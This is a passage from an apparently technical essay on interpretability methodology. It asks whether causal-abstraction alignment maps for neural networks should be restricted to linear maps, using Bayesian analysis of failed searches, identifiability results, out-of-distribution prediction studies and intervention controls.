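A simplicity prior needs a track record, and researchers can't compile one from variables they found with linear maps. The two networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to implement known algorithms don't provide independent cases either, even though linear maps gave perfect scores for the right algorithm. During this training, they fixed the alignment map to the identity and adjusted the network until swaps of chosen neurons had the right effects, so each variable had its own neurons by design. The experiment shows that researchers can use linear maps to reject the wrong algorithm, but not that networks tend to develop linear encodings when training doesn't specify the encoding.

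One clear case is enough to settle the empirical claim, but only for the model, layer, feature and inputs tested. A failed linear search counts as such a case only if other evidence shows that the model uses the variable.

### What a failed search shows

A researcher who finds a good linear map doesn't need to assume anything about how networks encode other variables. But if the search fails and the researcher concludes that the network does not compute the variable, they are making an empirical assumption, usually without stating it, that the network would encode the variable linearly.

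Suppose a linear search misses a linear variable 5% of the time, always misses a non-linear one, and never finds a variable that is absent. By Bayes' rule,

P(absent | failure) = P(absent) / [P(absent) + 0.05 × P(linear) + P(non-linear)].

The table compares two researchers who both start with even odds that the variable is absent, but disagree about how networks encode variables.

| Possibility | Researcher A, before | Researcher A, after | Researcher B, before | Researcher B, after |
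|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 50% | 87% | 50% | 66% |
| Present and linear | 45% | 4% | 25% | 2% |
| Present and non-linear | 5% | 9% | 25% | 33% |

After the same failed search, researcher B still assigns a one in three chance to the network using the variable in a non-linear form. Even a linear search that never missed a linear variable would raise B's confidence that the variable is absent only from 66% to 67%. A researcher who starts from even odds can be 95% confident of absence after this search only if they believe that at least 99.7% of the variables in use are linear, which is close to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

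The miss rate may also be higher than 5%. In one of the searches by Sutter and colleagues, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, so anyone who stopped at 5,000 steps would have reported a failure. Even the search with RevNets failed on one of the four extra Pythia training runs in which the model learned its task. RevNets are harder to tune than linear maps, but if linear searches also missed a quarter of linear variables, researcher A's 87% would fall to 75%.

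A search can also fail because the algorithm is missing a variable. Li and colleagues traced their score of 0.78 on "(o1 and o2) or o3" to a missing variable by grouping inputs according to whether swaps between them worked. When they made "o1 and o2" a separate variable, distributed alignment search (DAS) found it elsewhere in the network with a near-perfect score.

Requiring maps to be linear by definition can't justify the claim that "the network does not compute this variable". That claim needs a reason to think non-linear encodings are improbable, which a definition doesn't provide. Joshi and colleagues found a similar problem in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, where readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

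Researchers can strengthen a negative finding with a second, non-linear search, as long as that search can fail to find the variable. Suppose it finds 80% of non-linear variables and, like the linear search, never finds an absent variable. If both searches fail, researcher B's probability that the variable is absent rises to at least 89%. The second search could not provide this evidence if its map were flexible enough to match any algorithm, because it would never fail.

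### What has to be assumed before data determine a map

A successful search may still find several maps that fit equally well. Joshi and colleagues call such a set of indistinguishable hypotheses an equivalence class. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions together determine it, at least up to differences within the class.

Their example is an autoencoder, which encodes an input x with a function r and reconstructs it with a function q. Training minimises the reconstruction error

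‖x − q(r(x))‖².

For any invertible function a, we can replace r with a⁻¹ ∘ r and q with q ∘ a. The two changes cancel, so the error on each input stays the same. If one coordinate stood for speech and another for music, each may now stand for a mixture of the two. We therefore can't use the error to decide which version is right, whether a is a rotation or a non-linear function.

More varied data can narrow the choice of alignment map. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that recovers concepts, up to their order and scale, from pairs of texts in which the concepts change. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them. An alignment search likewise can't separate two variables that never vary independently in its inputs. The search is more constrained than an autoencoder because the algorithm specifies an output for every swap, but many maps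 may still produce those outputs.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove which differences between maps preserve causal abstractions. They divide a representation into blocks of coordinates, one for each high-level variable, and consider interventions that set whole blocks. An invertible re-description preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks if and only if it transforms each block separately, by any invertible function, and then possibly reorders the coordinates.

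Their counterexample has two binary variables, x1 and x2, each in its own block. Suppose we replace x1 with y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 if they match, and keep y2 = x2. This change is invertible, so it loses no information. But setting x1 to 0 now means copying the current value of y2 into y1, which no longer sets a block to a fixed value. Recovering x1 also requires both y1 and y2.

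The theorem helps to show that the linear restriction makes an empirical claim about a network, namely that some linear map separates the variable from everything else. Requiring linearity inside a variable's own block achieves nothing, because a non-linear re-description there does not change the effect of swapping the whole block. This is why a circle of weekdays poses no problem for the restriction when the whole circle has its own subspace. Between blocks, linearity is not enough to keep variables separate, since replacing (x1, x2) with (x1 + x2, x2) is linear and mixes them.

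The theorem assumes the blocks are already given. Zaghw and colleagues cite results that recover blocks from data under further assumptions, such as that the blocks are independent or that the data is a sum of separate terms, one from each block. Their guarantee also covers all abstractions at once, and a re-description that mixes blocks can still preserve a particular abstraction. Linearity is thus one of several possible assumptions, and data can leave the map undetermined even under that assumption.

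### Transfer to unseen names

Sutter and colleagues tested whether maps transfer to new names in indirect object identification. Their main experiments used different sentences to find and test each map, but the same names could appear in both sets. In an additional experiment with Pythia 410M, no name appeared in both sets.

When names could no longer repeat, even complex maps failed on the untrained model, although a RevNet had been near-perfect when repeats were allowed. On the trained model, a RevNet still reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and a linear map scored reasonably high. The untrained model's alignment seems to have depended on repeated names, while the trained model has some structure that carries over to new ones.

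This is good evidence against maps that work like lookup tables, but it doesn't favour linear maps over RevNets, since the RevNet did better on the new names. Transfer also doesn't always expose a false alignment, since RevNets on untrained equality networks and parasite features in trained language models worked on new inputs too.

### Predicting mistakes on new kinds of input

A harder test is whether an alignment found on familiar inputs can predict what the model does when the inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used alignments to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks:

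- indirect object identification
- PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two bounds
- RAVEL, which tests factual knowledge
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects
- UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows instructions

The algorithms for indirect object identification and PriceTag are well understood, while those for the other three tasks are only partly known. For each task, Huang and colleagues altered the inputs in two ways that left the task unchanged, for instance by adding typos or using names from another language. The model's accuracy fell in all ten altered settings, by 1 to 27 percentage points.

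Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes the variable's value from a new input and swaps it into several familiar inputs. If the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts, the method gives the model's answer to the new input a high score. The reasoning is that if the model computed the variable properly, the value should also work in other contexts. Value probing, which takes less compute, trains a linear classifier to recognise the variable's values and uses its confidence as the score.

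Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with linear probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows one alteration for each task, and its third column gives the best result among methods that don't use the aligned variable.

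| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy | Best method without the variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

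Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and improved average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs, where a linear probe at the end of the prompt did better on PriceTag (0.96 against 0.91) and the model's confidence did better on MMLU (0.81 against 0.79). The method can also depend on knowing how to extract the answer. With the new currency format, it scored 0.86 when the researchers extracted the answer from the text, but 0.62 when they scored only the first few tokens.

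Some of the improvement comes from the method itself, since running many swaps provides more information than a single probe. A fairer test is to train the same kind of probe on the aligned subspace and on everything outside it. The subspace gave better predictions in seven of the ten altered settings. It did worse on reworded indirect object prompts, scoring 0.67 against 0.75 for the rest of the activations.

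Higher IIA generally went with better predictions of the model's mistakes, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some subspaces in early layers had high IIA and still predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. They suggest that if two alignments have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that better predicts mistakes.

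The results support the linear restriction as a convention because the study's alignments all used linear subspaces and helped predict mistakes. They don't show that linear maps are the best choice, since the study did not try non-linear alignments. A RevNet that predicted mistakes better would favour a wider class of maps. Good prediction also doesn't prove that the model uses the variable as the algorithm describes, because anything that fails along with the real computation could predict mistakes too.

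### Untrained networks and removed subspaces

If a class of maps gives high IIA on an untrained network, as RevNets do, high IIA on a trained network is weak evidence that training produced the algorithm. Low IIA on the untrained network is less informative, because a parasite feature joins directions that may exist only after training. A map could therefore fail on the untrained network and still produce a false alignment on the trained one.

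Another test is to remove the aligned subspace and see whether the model gets worse at the task. Joshi and colleagues explain that a successful swap can't replace this test, because it shows that changing a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that the output depends on this component alone. To claim that the component is necessary for a particular answer, researchers have to show that the answer would have been different without it, and specify what else stays the same.

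A small effect, as with Llama's carry digit, is not decisive, because models can compensate for missing parts. A large effect can also mislead. In the two-neuron network that stores a radius and a direction, setting the first neuron to zero moves every state directly left or right of the origin to the origin. The network then loses the direction and classifies every such radius as small. Removing this one line damages both outputs, although the line isolates neither variable.

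### Whether swapped states stay within the normal range

A swap may also succeed by putting the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Some swap will land outside the natural states whatever shape they fill, unless that shape is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. Leaving the natural range therefore does not prove that the alignment is false.

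Some departures are harmless for a given claim. If later layers depend only on the sign of a coordinate, replacing one positive value with an unusual positive value has no effect on them. Other departures activate a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden neurons that assigns inputs to class A or class B. The third neuron is inactive for every natural state. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the class B states changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third neuron. The intervention therefore produces the expected answer through a mechanism that no natural member of class A uses. In an extended version of the network, the same change can lead to a third class, depending on the context.

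To reduce such departures, they add a second term to the loss. For each swap, they average natural states with the variable values that the swapped state should have, and penalise the swapped state's distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

In another experiment, on artificial data with ten classes, maps trained on one group of classes transferred better to another group when training used only the distance penalty rather than the usual loss. Across these tests, the distance between swapped and natural states accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy. This suggests that researchers could anticipate later failures by measuring this distance on familiar inputs, which takes little compute, but the evidence comes from small networks and artificial data.

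Distance alone can't rule out a contrived non-linear map. The map in the triviality theorem could send each swapped state to an unused point very close to a natural state with the required answer. Requiring some input to produce exactly the swapped state would block this but also reject many ordinary linear swaps.

### When only a non-linear map passes

The most direct evidence against the empirical claim would be a variable that a non-linear map can isolate and no linear map can, under these controls. The non-linear map would have to work on unseen inputs, fail on untrained networks, and keep the states created by swapping close to those the network produces naturally. Removing the variable should impair the network's performance on the task, and the map should predict the network's mistakes better than any linear subspace does. The search for a linear map would have to include subspaces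 of every possible dimension, because a variable with a curved encoding can still occupy a linear subspace that no other variable uses.

The results with separate names meet part of this description. The RevNet aligned the trained Pythia model perfectly and failed on the untrained one. But the linear map also did reasonably well, so this case does not require a non-linear map. The gap between the two maps could come from a slightly curved encoding or from the RevNet doing some of the computation itself.

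Sutter and colleagues found another possible case in networks trained normally on "(A and B) or (B and C)". In the last two layers, linear IIA for the algorithm that computes the two conjunctions rose early in training and later fell, while RevNet IIA stayed near-perfect. They hypothesize that the network may first encode the conjunctions in a simple form and later in one that only RevNets can detect. However, RevNets often scored above 80% on this task even before the network was trained, so the result fails the control with untrained networks.

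Even if a non-linear map passed every control, other maps could also pass, and non-linear maps can produce parasite features in even more ways than linear ones. A map with a short formula that the researchers chose before the test, such as polar coordinates for the radius, would be more convincing than a large RevNet fitted afterwards.

### Results that would count on every reading

A single non-linear variable would refute one local empirical claim but barely affect the prior or the convention. Evidence that bears on all three readings would have to cover many variables. Suppose researchers identify, without relying on linear maps, 50 variables that several large language models use. For instance, they might choose variables that a model can report when asked, where its reporting errors reappear in its final answers.

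The result would count against the restriction on every reading if thorough linear searches isolated only 20 of the 50 variables, while simple non-linear maps isolated the other 30 and passed all the controls. The claim of linearity would then be false for those 30 variables in the models and layers tested. A prior that strongly favours linear encodings would have a poor record. The convention would exclude most of the algorithms that could help researchers predict what the models do. If 40% of the variables a model uses were linear, and linear searches again missed 5% of those, a failed search would raise the probability of absence from 50% to only 62%.

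The restriction would gain support if linear searches isolated 48 of the 50 variables and rejected algorithms that the models were known not to use, and if non-linear maps predicted mistakes no better than linear ones. The empirical claim would then be true in 48 cases, the prior would have a good record, and researchers would lose little by adopting the convention. With 96% of variables in use linear, the probability that a variable is absent would rise from 50% to 92% after a failed search. Researchers could then report that the variable is probably absent, citing the survey as evidence that non-linear encodings are rare.
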